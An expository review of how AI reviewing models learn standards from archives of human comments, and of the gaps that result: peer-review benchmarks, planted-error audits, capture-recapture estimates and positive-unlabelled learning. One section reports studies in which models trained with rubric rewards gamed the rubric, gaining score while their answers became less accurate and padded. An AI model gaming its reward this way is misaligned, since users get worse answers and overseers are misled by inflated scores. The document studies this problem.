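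Interviews with four expert tutors in earlier research produced a three-step framework: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide on its purpose. Cho and colleagues recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave each group different guidance, and asked each person to reply to five mistakes. The table gives the average difference between the experts' scores and the novices', on a scale of 0 to 10 that combines usefulness and caring.

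| Guidance | Novices | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, without reading any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model's steps from conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| Model's steps from conversations, no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps from conversations reduced the gap by 0.517 points more than the experts' own framework. In a separate study, where GPT-4o itself wrote replies to 122 mistakes, the same steps beat the experts' framework by 0.246 points. Both differences were statistically significant. The conversations mattered, because a model that hadn't read any wrote nine steps that helped no more than the interviews did. Not limiting the number of steps also mattered.

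GPT-4o also gave the scores. Cho and colleagues compared its ratings of 40 replies with those of eight experienced tutors, and the rankings agreed fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The main results also held when another company's model did the scoring, and when the whole first study was run with newer models.

Novices who had the model's steps outscored those who had the interview framework mainly on caring, by 0.82 points, with no clear difference in usefulness. The model's second step is to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Great job". In the experts' framework, encouraging the student is one of about ten options. The framework looks more like a scheme for classifying replies than advice for a beginner, so the experts might have done better if they had been asked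 what to tell a beginner. General advice from a college website, which had nothing about mathematics, helped GPT-4o about as much overall as the steps from conversations, although the steps produced more useful replies.

These scores also don't measure how faithfully the model recovered the experts' knowledge. A close copy of the experts would have scored the same as they did, but when GPT-4o followed the steps from conversations, its replies scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' own.

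The study is still encouraging, because the model found a habit in the experts' behaviour that their framework had obscured. A model can learn what experts do without their explaining it, but it still needs a record of them doing it. In this study, experts had written a reply to every mistake, usually next to a novice's weaker reply to the same one. Past reviews are a less complete record, because reviewers comment on only some faults and nobody writes down what a worse reviewer would have said.

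### The taste of one researcher

Averages over a whole field hide disagreements between its members. In Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of research proposals, and a system tried to predict their choices on ten more pairs each. The system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. It then calculates:

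preference for A over B = sum of (weight × difference in score on each criterion) + adjustments from conditional rules

In an invented example, proposal A scores two points higher than B on novelty and one point lower on generality. A researcher who gives both criteria a weight of 1 prefers A, because 2 − 1 = 1. A researcher who gives generality a weight of 3 instead prefers B, because 2 − 3 = −1. They agree on the scores but choose differently. Two of the real researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so no single set of weights could have predicted both.

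But learning each person's weights helped very little. The full system scored 0.693 and the shared weights alone scored 0.680, on a measure that gives more credit for choices the researcher was sure about. With 70 test comparisons, that is a difference of about one comparison. The shared weights came from a panel of language models that could see how each project had turned out, not from researchers' choices. Starting from a shared standard seems useful, since the best of the other methods scored 0.642. But 15 decisions are too few to learn much about one person from.

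An organisation's archive may hold thousands of decisions by a single reviewer. Fan and colleagues keep the weights readable, so a manager could see that one reviewer cares about speed and another about simplicity, and decide which of them the organisation agrees with.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All of this assumes that decisions reveal what people want, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that they can't do so without further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces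 π regardless of the values.

Suppose a reviewer rejects every change with badly chosen names and approves changes without tests. Each of these explanations fits the decisions perfectly:

| What the reviewer wants | How the reviewer decides | What a model that served this aim would do |
|---|---|---|
| Good names; tests don't matter | Sensibly | Reject bad names, ignore tests |
| Good names and tests | Sensibly, but overlooks missing tests | Reject bad names and missing tests |
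| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Anything |
| Bad names | Always picks the option they like least | Reject good names |

More decisions of the same kind wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and the problem remains.

They argue that choosing the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, fails too. The third explanation in the table is almost as short as any can be, because it adds nearly nothing to a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation has to be longer, since it must specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which all the person's values are reversed and the planner chooses the worst option instead of the best. The two reversals cancel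 out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour.

This second part of the argument is less secure than the first. Showing that the true explanation is complicated doesn't show that a false one is simpler, since people's actual aims and habits may be the simplest explanation of their behaviour. The argument may also prove too much. A single law stating that whatever happened had to happen could explain the history of the universe, but physicists don't conclude from this that simplicity is useless in finding laws of nature. This reply doesn't address the opposite explanation, though. Physicists can also test their laws by prediction, which wouldn't help here because all four explanations of the reviewer predict the same decisions.

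A few modest assumptions remove most of the strange explanations, such as that people usually try to get what they want, and that they make fewer mistakes when they have more time or more is at stake. Jeon and colleagues' rule that people choose better options more often is another such assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share assumptions like these. Learning from decisions can still work despite the theorem, but someone has to supply the assumptions and can't check them against the decisions alone.

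Modest assumptions can rule out the possibility that a reviewer wants bad names, but not show whether the reviewer is indifferent to tests or overlooks them. An organisation would most like to know the latter. The distinction is unnecessary for predicting the reviewer's decisions, but a model meant to review better than people do must copy some of their habits and correct others. A past comment from the reviewer, such as "we really should test this, but it can wait", could settle the question.

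### What decisions add to comments

Decisions are most useful for finding out how much each criterion matters. In the invented conference of 100 papers, reviewers commented on the minor flaw in 50 papers and the fatal flaw in 40, so a count of comments would rank the minor flaw first. The decisions reverse that order. The conference accepted 2 of the 40 papers with the fatal flaw and 28 of the 60 without it. It accepted 15 of the 50 papers with the minor flaw and 15 of the 50 without it, so the minor flaw made no difference. This calculation requires the rejected papers, as well as the comments to identify which papers had which flaw.

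The decisions don't show why the fatal flaw matters or why two papers were accepted despite it. Without those reasons, a model has no basis for judging whether the next unusual paper deserves the same exception.

Decisions also don't reveal a requirement that all the work meets, such as the invented software team's rule on licences. The team's 1,000 decisions would be the same without that rule if its developers had never copied code that the rule prohibits.

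## Testing and using a standard that has gaps

Developers usually grade a reviewing model against human comments from the same archive as its training data. A requirement missing from the training data is therefore usually missing from the test too, and a gap in what the model has learned does more harm when the test doesn't reveal it.

### Ten faults, four comments

Suppose a paper has ten real faults and its reviewers wrote about four of them. Three models review the paper, and each finds those four. Model A also finds three of the other six faults, model B adds nothing, and model C adds three false complaints. In the test, precision is the share of a model's comments that match a human comment, and recall is the share of human comments that the model matched.

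| Model | Comments | Precision in the test | Recall in the test | Comments that are right | Real faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 57% (4 of 7) | 100% | 7 of 7 | 7 of 10 |
| B | 4 | 100% | 100% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 |
| C | 7 | 57% (4 of 7) | 100% | 4 of 7 | 4 of 10 |

The test gives A and C the same scores and ranks B first, although A finds every fault B finds and three more. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring model will therefore discard A, the best reviewer.

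Real reviews may record far fewer than four in ten flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. A test that used those reviews as its answer key would count nearly every correct report of the flaw as an error.

Code review has the same problem. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *RovoDev Code Reviewer* that the usual tests measure only how closely a model's comments resemble human ones. Atlassian counts how often developers change a line after a comment on it. This count can include useful comments that no human made, but it can't include faults that the AI reviewer missed.

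### What training on reviews changes

In *Beyond Rating* (April 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues published a benchmark of AI reviews that uses 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. A language model splits every review into single points and decides which of the AI's points match a human reviewer's. Because reviewers often disagree, recall depends only on the reviewer the AI matched best. The benchmark includes two models trained on reviews and Llama models of the same sizes without that training.

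| Model | Share of a reviewer's criticisms found | Share of its own criticisms that match | Average error in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16% | 22% | 2.51 |
| OpenReviewer 8B, trained on reviews | 19% | 30% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 16% | 26% | 2.32 |
| CycleReviewer 70B, trained on reviews | 20% | 30% | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.2, general model | 42% | 19% | 1.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, general model | 46% | 23% | 1.14 |

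The review-trained models were much closer to human reviewers in their ratings, and closer in the mix of subjects they criticised. But they found hardly any more of the specific weaknesses that reviewers had named. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because the review-trained models kept their original ones.

The two large general models found more than twice as many of the reviewers' criticisms, but about four fifths of the criticisms they made didn't match any reviewer's. Li and colleagues attribute this to broader reviews and consider it an acceptable tradeoff. They may be right, but the benchmark can't show whether the unmatched criticisms are true, like model A's, or false, like model C's.

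Li and colleagues also left out papers whose reviewers gave very different ratings. This reduces noise, but it can also remove papers in which only one reviewer noticed a serious fault, and those would be especially useful in a test. Li and colleagues conclude that models should focus on the same things as human experts, since models that found more of the reviewers' criticisms also predicted ratings better. But the same reviewers wrote the comments and gave the ratings, so this result can't show that they looked at the right things.

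### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can avoid the circularity by planting errors themselves, because they then know where the faults are. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters, such as an abstract that contradicts the results. A subtle citation error slightly changes a quoted value, while a blatant one reverses the cited paper's conclusion. Three language models from different companies judged whether each review identified each error.

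| Errors found | OpenReviewer 8B | GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning: citations | 0% | 29% | 58% |
| Machine learning: numbers | 2% | 80% | 91% |
| Machine learning: mathematics | 0% | 78% | 91% |
| Machine learning: general | 4% | 69% | 84% |
| Machine learning: all | 1.7% | 64% | 81% |
| Astrophysics: all | 1.1% | 61% | 61% |

A model can resemble human reviewers and still miss almost every planted error. OpenReviewer caught only five of the 357, missing every error in citations and mathematics and nearly all the blatant ones. Yet in *Beyond Rating*, its criticisms matched human ones more often than the criticisms from GPT-5.2, an earlier version of GPT-5.5, did, and its ratings were also closer to human ratings.

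This doesn't prove that training on reviews made OpenReviewer worse. It is much smaller than GPT-5.5, it received only the first 15 pages of each paper, and Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test the untrained Llama model for comparison. But the human reviewers in the experiment that Kim and colleagues cite did about as badly, reporting one planted flaw in 79 reviews, or 1.3%. The comparison is loose because the papers and flaws were different. Still, a model that accurately imitates reviewers who rarely report such errors should score about this low.

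Citation errors were also difficult for general models. Finding one often requires opening the cited paper, and a human review doesn't show that the reviewer did this if the citation is correct. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found only 18% of citation errors even with detailed instructions. Skepthical, the system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, must read the cited paper for every key claim, and it found 47%. Claude Code, a general agent, could have opened the cited papers but never did.

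When Zubeldia and colleagues simply asked Claude Code for a referee report, it found 29% of the astrophysics errors and 34% of the machine-learning errors. With instructions that described the checks to make, it found 61% and 73%. It also wrote 21 scripts to check calculations in the astrophysics papers. With the simple request, it had written none. General models can therefore make many checks that they skip unless asked, and past comments often don't show which checks to ask for.

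The study also measured false alarms by having models and software judge the merits of each complaint about an unaltered paper. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints were clearly false, but the leading systems' complaints about mathematics were much less reliable, and 67% of those on machine-learning papers were false. One person compared the error-detection verdicts for only one paper, and nobody checked the false-alarm verdicts.

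Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak also deleted important information. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. None of the systems flagged these omissions, though a careful reviewer would want to know whether the authors had reported only the results that worked.

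The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. Litvak didn't check whether the comments that matched no planted error were right, so a system could have improved its score by flagging problems with almost everything.

Planted-error tests also have gaps, because they contain only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In *FLAWS* (2025), a language model identifies the main claims of each of 623 papers and writes errors that undermine them, rather than working from a fixed list. This makes the errors more relevant to each paper, but they are still limited to what a model could think of. Zubeldia and colleagues also left out questions without a clear right answer, such as whether a paper is novel or important. For code, Khan and colleagues recommend tests that build and run the program, which could confirm a reported fault even if no reviewer had mentioned it.

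### When the learned standard decides

Gaps do more harm when a model's verdict determines what an organisation accepts. Suppose a company replaces its human reviewers with the model from the earlier example, which flags every bad name but no race conditions. The reviewers had caught a fifth of the race conditions, so the accepted code now has better names but more race conditions, even if nobody tries to game the model.

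Using the learned standard as a training reward can make this worse, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions. They based the reward on how many criteria in a rubric each answer met. Another model graded the answers, and in the main test it agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria.

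Judges from the same panel then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (up 1.07 points), but less accurate (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and much less concise (down 2.91).

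A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on errors or other things to avoid. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria for what to include to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria for what to avoid fell slightly. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and models did all the judging.

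*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds a similar effect but attributes it partly to how the criteria are added up. Training raised a small model's score on the usual medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a simple test of the rubric, merely naming a relevant item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore make up for a missing emergency referral with a few easy additions.

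When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group, they recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, which also adds conditions that make an answer fail, raised the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. So the loss may come from both missing criteria and simply adding up the scores for each criterion. In creative writing and general dialogue, though, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes another remedy, scoring a random selection of the criteria during training. That may make it harder to exploit a few easy criteria, but it can't reward an answer for meeting a criterion that the rubric lacks.

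These rubrics weren't based on reviewers' comments, and rubrics that were would probably have different gaps. Most comments are complaints, so a rubric based on them should contain more about what to avoid. It would still lack requirements that human authors almost always met, and a model that writes papers has different habits. For example, human authors seldom invent references, so older reviews rarely object to invented ones, but language models sometimes produce them. If the rubric rewards citing related work and doesn't penalise invented references, training could encourage the model to invent more.

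### AI-written reviews in the archive

Archives now contain many comments that models wrote. The detection company Pangram classed 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, a figure that *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses for its own analysis. The share classed as entirely AI-written depends on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports that, on reviews of about 600 papers from that conference, Pangram's detector classed 24% as AI-generated and another 32% as refined by AI, while *Sem-Detect*'s own detector gave 5% and 61%. Both detectors indicate that AI helped to write more than half of these reviews.

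At another large conference, ICML 2026, organisers banned AI for some reviews and allowed it for others, but only to understand papers and polish text. Pangram classed 52.2% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the looser policy. It classed the rest as AI-generated or mixed. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway.

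A developer who collects such reviews as human examples will train the next model partly on the output of earlier ones. AI-written reviews may already affect tests. About 30% of the human reviews in the *Beyond Rating* test come from ICLR 2026. If 21% of those were AI-generated, about 230 AI-written reviews are part of the test's human standard. Li and colleagues ran an AI detector, which classed only 3% of the human reviews as AI-written. But it classed none of GPT-5.2's reviews as AI-written, so it probably would have missed many of the AI-written reviews in the human set.

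In code review, AI comments often appear under the tool's own name, so developers can leave them out of a training set. But there may be fewer human comments left to learn from. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found that an AI reviewer at Atlassian reduced the number of human-written comments by 35.6%.

### Does the range of criticism narrow?

How much this feedback loop narrows criticism should depend on how many reviews people still write. Suppose human reviewers raise a certain criterion in 5% of their reviews, and each new model raises it half as often as the reviews it learned from. If AI writes a constant share of all reviews, the criterion's frequency eventually settles at:

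frequency = 5% × (1 − AI share) ÷ (1 − AI share ÷ 2)

If AI writes 20% of the reviews, the criterion still appears in 4.4% of all reviews. If AI writes 90%, it appears in only 0.9%, so a rubric builder with a 1% threshold would drop it. If AI writes every review, the criterion's frequency halves each time the loop repeats, until the criterion disappears. The loop could also widen the range of criticism if models raise some criteria more often than people do. The planted-error tests suggest that general models can catch faults that reviewers rarely mention.

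The best evidence that AI changes the criteria comes from Abdulhai and colleagues. They studied about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers, each with one review classed as human-written and one classed as AI-generated, and used a language model to identify the strengths and weaknesses in each review. The AI-generated reviews focused less on clarity, relevance and impact, and more on reproducibility, scalability and practical use. Their scores averaged about one point higher.

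Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as an explanation, but not differences between reviewers. Reviewers who let AI write their reviews may have less time or expertise, and the detector may have misclassified some reviews. A change in emphasis also doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range. Abdulhai and colleagues have more direct evidence of narrowing, from essays. Students who revised their own essays changed the content in many different directions, but models from three companies all changed the same essays in a similar direction.

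The ICML experiment offers only limited reassurance about AI-written reviews. The organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the two AI policies, and the policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. But many reviewers used AI under both policies, and the share of human-written reviews differed by only 13 percentage points among the randomly assigned reviewers. If AI-written reviews score one point higher on ICLR's ten-point scale, that difference would change the average by only about 0.07 points on ICML's six-point scale, roughly the experiment's margin of error. Kim and colleagues compared scores, length and quality ratings, but not the criteria that reviewers raised.

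Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, argue that machine reviewing will favour conventional research and lead scientists to write for the machine. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. The ICLR and ICML results also don't show what happens when a model learns from an archive that AI has already changed. To find out, researchers could train successive models on archives with known shares of AI-written reviews, and record which criteria still appear in each new model's reviews.

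## Measuring and repairing the gaps

Before training a model, an organisation can estimate some of what its archive lacks and fill in part of it. The easiest methods reuse existing comments, while others need reviewers to look at old work again or record more about new work.

### Estimating what reviewers missed

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In the early 1990s, researchers at Bell Labs applied this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspections, in which several people search the same document for defects.

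Suppose two reviewers independently examine the same design. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, so it is reasonable to guess that the second reviewer found half of all the faults. If 10 is half, the total is 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different faults, so about four of the estimated 20 remain unfound. Chapman's correction for small numbers gives an estimated total of 19.4, and it still works when the reviewers' lists share no faults.

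The calculation assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose a design has 10 easy faults, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 10 faults, and 6.6 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 15 faults, which would leave about two unfound, when almost 17 are. The estimate is too low because the reviewers mostly find the same easy faults, and the formula takes a high overlap to mean that they have found most of the faults. A fault that neither reviewer can see, or that both always let pass, has no effect on the estimate.

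Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Reviewers who specialise in different kinds of fault will find few of the same ones. Shared faults also go uncounted if reviewers describe them in different words and nobody matches the descriptions. If someone recognised only four of the six shared faults in the example, the estimate would rise from 20 to 30. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares these missed matches to the "ghost" individuals that enter wildlife counts when biologists misidentify an animal.

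Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested the method in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, using inspections of eight requirements documents by professionals at a NASA centre. Each document had between 15 and 29 known defects and at least six inspectors, so the researchers could try every possible team of two, three or more. The standard estimate was typically 45% too low with two inspectors and 34% too low with three. They recommend using at least four inspectors and a formula called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

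Briand and colleagues tried to correct the estimates by scaling each one up by the usual error, but this failed for individual documents. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and estimates that had been about right became too high.

Two reviewers may still be enough for a yes-or-no decision, where a rough estimate can be good enough. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated code inspections to test whether an estimate could show which documents needed a second inspection. Chapman's version did best, and using it was better than never reinspecting, though this result comes from simulated reviewers.

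There is less evidence from ordinary projects. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, studied requirements documents from a student project in which nobody had planted defects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most studies favoured the jackknife but that the field lacked experience of using it in practice.

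Many review archives also lack the information the method needs. In a typical code review system, reviewers see each other's comments and few will repeat a point a colleague has already made, so their lists have almost nothing in common. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for cases where nobody recorded the overlap, but describes them as likely to be less precise. Reviews of papers are more suitable when reviewers write their first reports separately.

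A language model could serve as a cheap extra reviewer, but models share blind spots too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had models review 110 faulty programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A single reading by one model flagged 10.7% of them on average, and eight readings together flagged 30%. If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of flagging each program, eight readings would have flagged about 60%.

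Twenty readings by models from three families still missed 57 of the 110 programs. Two models later judged that in 44 of those 57, the written specification didn't settle what the program should do, and extra reviewers are of little use when nobody has told them the requirement.

### Giving some comments more weight

If a team knows the comment probability for a kind of fault, it can estimate how many faults the comments stand for:

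estimated faults = comments ÷ comment probability

In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, reviewers commented on 60% of authorisation faults, so six comments represent 10 faults. They commented on 72% of naming faults, so 144 comments represent 200. A developer can correct for this in training by counting each authorisation comment 1.67 times and each naming comment 1.39 times.

This corrects how common each fault appears, but it doesn't show how much each one matters. The ratio of naming faults to authorisation faults falls only from 24:1 to 20:1, so a model still needs the team's decisions or someone's judgement to learn which fault is worse.

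The correction is unreliable when the comment probability is low. If reviewers are estimated to comment on 2% of faults of a certain kind, each comment counts as 50 faults, so one mistaken comment adds 50 to the estimated number of faults. If the true probability is 4%, that number is twice as high as it should be.

The method fails when the probability of a comment is zero, because there are no comments to multiply. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is consistent with any number of faults. Weights can't help with the team's licence rule either, because a program rejected every violation before review, so reviewers never had one to comment on.

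### Treating silence as unknown

Weighting the comments doesn't settle how to label work that has none. Positive-unlabelled learning treats that work as unknown instead of correct. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, compare the problem to medical records, which list a patient's diagnosed diseases but usually not the ones the patient doesn't have. A missing diagnosis may only mean that the patient never saw a doctor. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives an example closer to review, in which doctors test healthy and ill patients but store only the positive results.

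The simplest version of the method needs no special kind of model. A developer trains an ordinary model to predict whether a change will receive a comment about a particular rule, and then divides:

chance of a violation = predicted chance of a comment ÷ comment probability

In the earlier race condition example, dividing the predicted 20% by a comment probability of 0.2 gives 100%, so the corrected model flags every race condition it recognises instead of passing them all.

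The method assumes that every comment is right, so someone first has to remove comments that are mistaken or report no fault. It also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to comment on every violation of a given rule, but they probably comment more often on obvious ones. Suppose they comment on 40% of obvious race conditions and 5% of subtle ones, with an average of 20%. For code with a subtle one, the model predicts a 5% chance of a comment. Dividing by the average gives only a 25% chance of a violation, so the model would still pass the faults that reviewers most need help with.

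Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, relax this assumption by letting the probability of a label depend on each example's features. For code review, these could include the reviewer, the size of the change and the file's position in the list. Allowing for labeling bias improved their models, even when they didn't know exactly how the bias worked.

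The comment probability is harder to find because, as Bekker and Davis explain, it can't be estimated from the labels without further assumptions. One solution is to find a group of cases that are all certain to be violations. If a program confirms that 50 old names break the convention, and reviewers commented on 36 of them, the comment probability for that group is 72%. It may be lower for violations that are harder to detect.

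Missing comments also complicate testing. If the commented violations are a fair sample of all violations, the share of them that a model flags is a fair estimate of its recall. Its precision remains unknown, but Bekker and Davis describe a score that doesn't require it:

score = recall² ÷ share of all changes that the model flags

A model that catches 80% of the commented violations by flagging 25% of changes scores 2.56. One that catches 90% by flagging half of all changes scores only 1.62, because it flags twice as many changes for a small gain in recall. Developers could use this score to choose between models without treating every uncommented flag as an error.

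### Reviewing old work again

The most direct way to measure the comment probability is to choose old changes at random, including ones nobody commented on, and have reviewers check each against every known rule. The team can then count how many of the violations had received a comment at the time.

This second review will miss faults too. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which inspections found an average of only 57% of the defects in code and design documents. They also cite an experiment by Porter and colleagues in which two inspectors did about as well as four and clearly better than one. Using two people therefore makes sense, although two are too few for a reliable estimate of what they both missed.

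Work that passes the second review may still contain faults. Dong prepared supposedly error-free reports and datasets to measure how often a model reviewer raised false alarms, but some of the alarms identified real errors.

A team can also re-review comments instead of code, which takes less time. When Google's AutoCommenter was in early use, Vijayvergiya and colleagues asked 15 developers to rate about 370 of its comments. The developers found 60% useful. The poor comments were concentrated on certain rules, and blocking 17 links to such rules would have raised the figure to 74%. However, the developers saw only comments that the tool had posted, so they couldn't identify problems it had missed.

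### Recording what passed

A checklist can capture checks that reviewers make but don't otherwise record. For each rule, the reviewer records that the work passed, that it failed, that the rule doesn't apply, or that they didn't check. Without the last option, reviewers who are short of time may record a pass for rules they didn't check. Unlike any reweighting of old comments, a checklist can show that reviewers care about a rule that nobody breaks.

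A checklist of 30 rules, at 20 seconds each, adds 10 minutes to every review, or 167 hours over 1,000 changes. Vijayvergiya and colleagues report that code review at Google already takes thousands of developer-years each year. Using the full checklist on a random 5% of changes would cut the extra time to about eight hours and still show how often work meets each rule.

Explicit instructions can also change what a reviewer finds. The planted-error tests showed this for language models. Dong measured the effect of adding one sentence that told a model to look for what the visible tests didn't cover. The model flagged 31 percentage points more of the faulty programs, but also 21 points more of the correct ones. In a related test, authors' revisions after such a review didn't clearly pass more of the hidden tests. Adding an item to a checklist can therefore produce many new complaints without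 improving the work much.

The scope of each item also affects what a reviewer flags. Dong had a model review scientific programs in which each piece of code carried out one step of a larger problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the model flagged 69% of the correct pieces, sometimes because a piece didn't solve all of it. When the instructions focused on the step, this fell to 36%, but the share of faulty pieces it flagged also fell, from 88% to 73%.

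Unlike the models that did these reviews, human reviewers may get bored and tick a box without doing the check. Briand and colleagues warn of a similar danger when an organisation sets a minimum number of defects for each inspection, because inspectors may stop looking once they reach that number.

Even an accurate tick can mislead. In another of Dong's tests, a program checked whether the numbers in a report matched their sources. It caught all 49 reports with a mismatch, but passed all 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The numbers in those 25 did match, but someone could easily have taken that to mean the results were sound. A model reviewer flagged 23 of the 25.

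To discourage reviewers from ticking rules they haven't checked, a team can require evidence for each pass, such as the name of the test the reviewer ran. A colleague can then repeat a few of the checks. This takes still more time, so it is best kept for rules where a missed fault would be serious.

### Asking reviewers why they said nothing

A second review can find a fault that nobody mentioned, but it can't explain the silence. Vijayvergiya and colleagues list several reasons that reviewers at Google may have left a violation out of the training data. A reviewer may comment on a problem once and expect the author to fix it everywhere, may not know the rule, or may be looking only at the lines that changed. Each reason has a different consequence for a model:

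| Reviewer's answer | What a developer should do with the silence |
|---|---|
| "I didn't notice it" | Label the code as a violation |
| "I'd already said it about another line" | Label the code as a violation and link it to that comment |
| "I told the author in person" | Label the code as a violation and write down what the reviewer said |
| "It didn't matter there" | Record an exception, with the reason |
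| "I don't agree with that rule" | Ask the team which standard it wants |

Asking reviewers about a particular fault soon after the review is better than asking them for general criteria, since experts leave out much of what they do when they describe it from memory. The answers may still be unreliable. Some reviewers will say they deliberately let a fault pass because admitting they missed it is more embarrassing, and a developer who believed them would record an exception that doesn't exist.

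### Limiting what the model claims

Some gaps will remain, so a model's comments should show how much evidence supports each rule. The model can cite the past comments behind each rule. Readers would then notice when part of a rule has no source, as was true of 16 of the 56 clauses that Asada and colleagues traced at GA technologies.

AutoCommenter does something similar by linking each comment to one of Google's written rules. Vijayvergiya and colleagues gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of Google's developers in July 2023 and found no significant change in how long reviews took. The links let the team block comments on outdated rules without retraining the model. But some links led to a long page or a section with several guidelines, so code authors could struggle to tell which one applied. A citation should therefore lead to a specific comment or sentence.

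A citation shows that a rule has a source, but not whether the archive covers the subject well. To show coverage, developers can report how many comments support each rule, how many reviewers wrote them, when the latest one appeared, and how many changes the rule could have applied to. Six comments by one reviewer in one week are weaker evidence of a team's standard than six comments by six reviewers over three years.

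When the archive has few comments on a rule, the model can refer the change to a person. The number of comments is a safer trigger for this than the model's own confidence, which is a useful guide for the models trained on journal tiers but is less reliable here. AutoCommenter needed a separate confidence threshold for each rule, calculated from past examples, and a rule with six comments has too few examples to set one.

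There seems to be no published trial of a reviewing model that refers work to people because its archive is thin. The simulations by El-Emam and Laitenberger suggest that even a rough estimate of missed faults can usefully guide second reviews, but organisations often don't do them. The same paper cites a Hewlett-Packard survey in which more than half of respondents had never re-inspected anything, and a report from AT&T of modules that nobody re-inspected although the data indicated a need for it.

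Another possible trigger is disagreement between two readings by the same model. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes 167 cases in which a model rejected a correct program and then reviewed it again. The model accepted the program the second time in only 28 cases. A system that referred changes only when two readings disagreed would have missed the other 139, or 83%. Using a different model for the second reading might help, but its errors may be correlated with the first model's.

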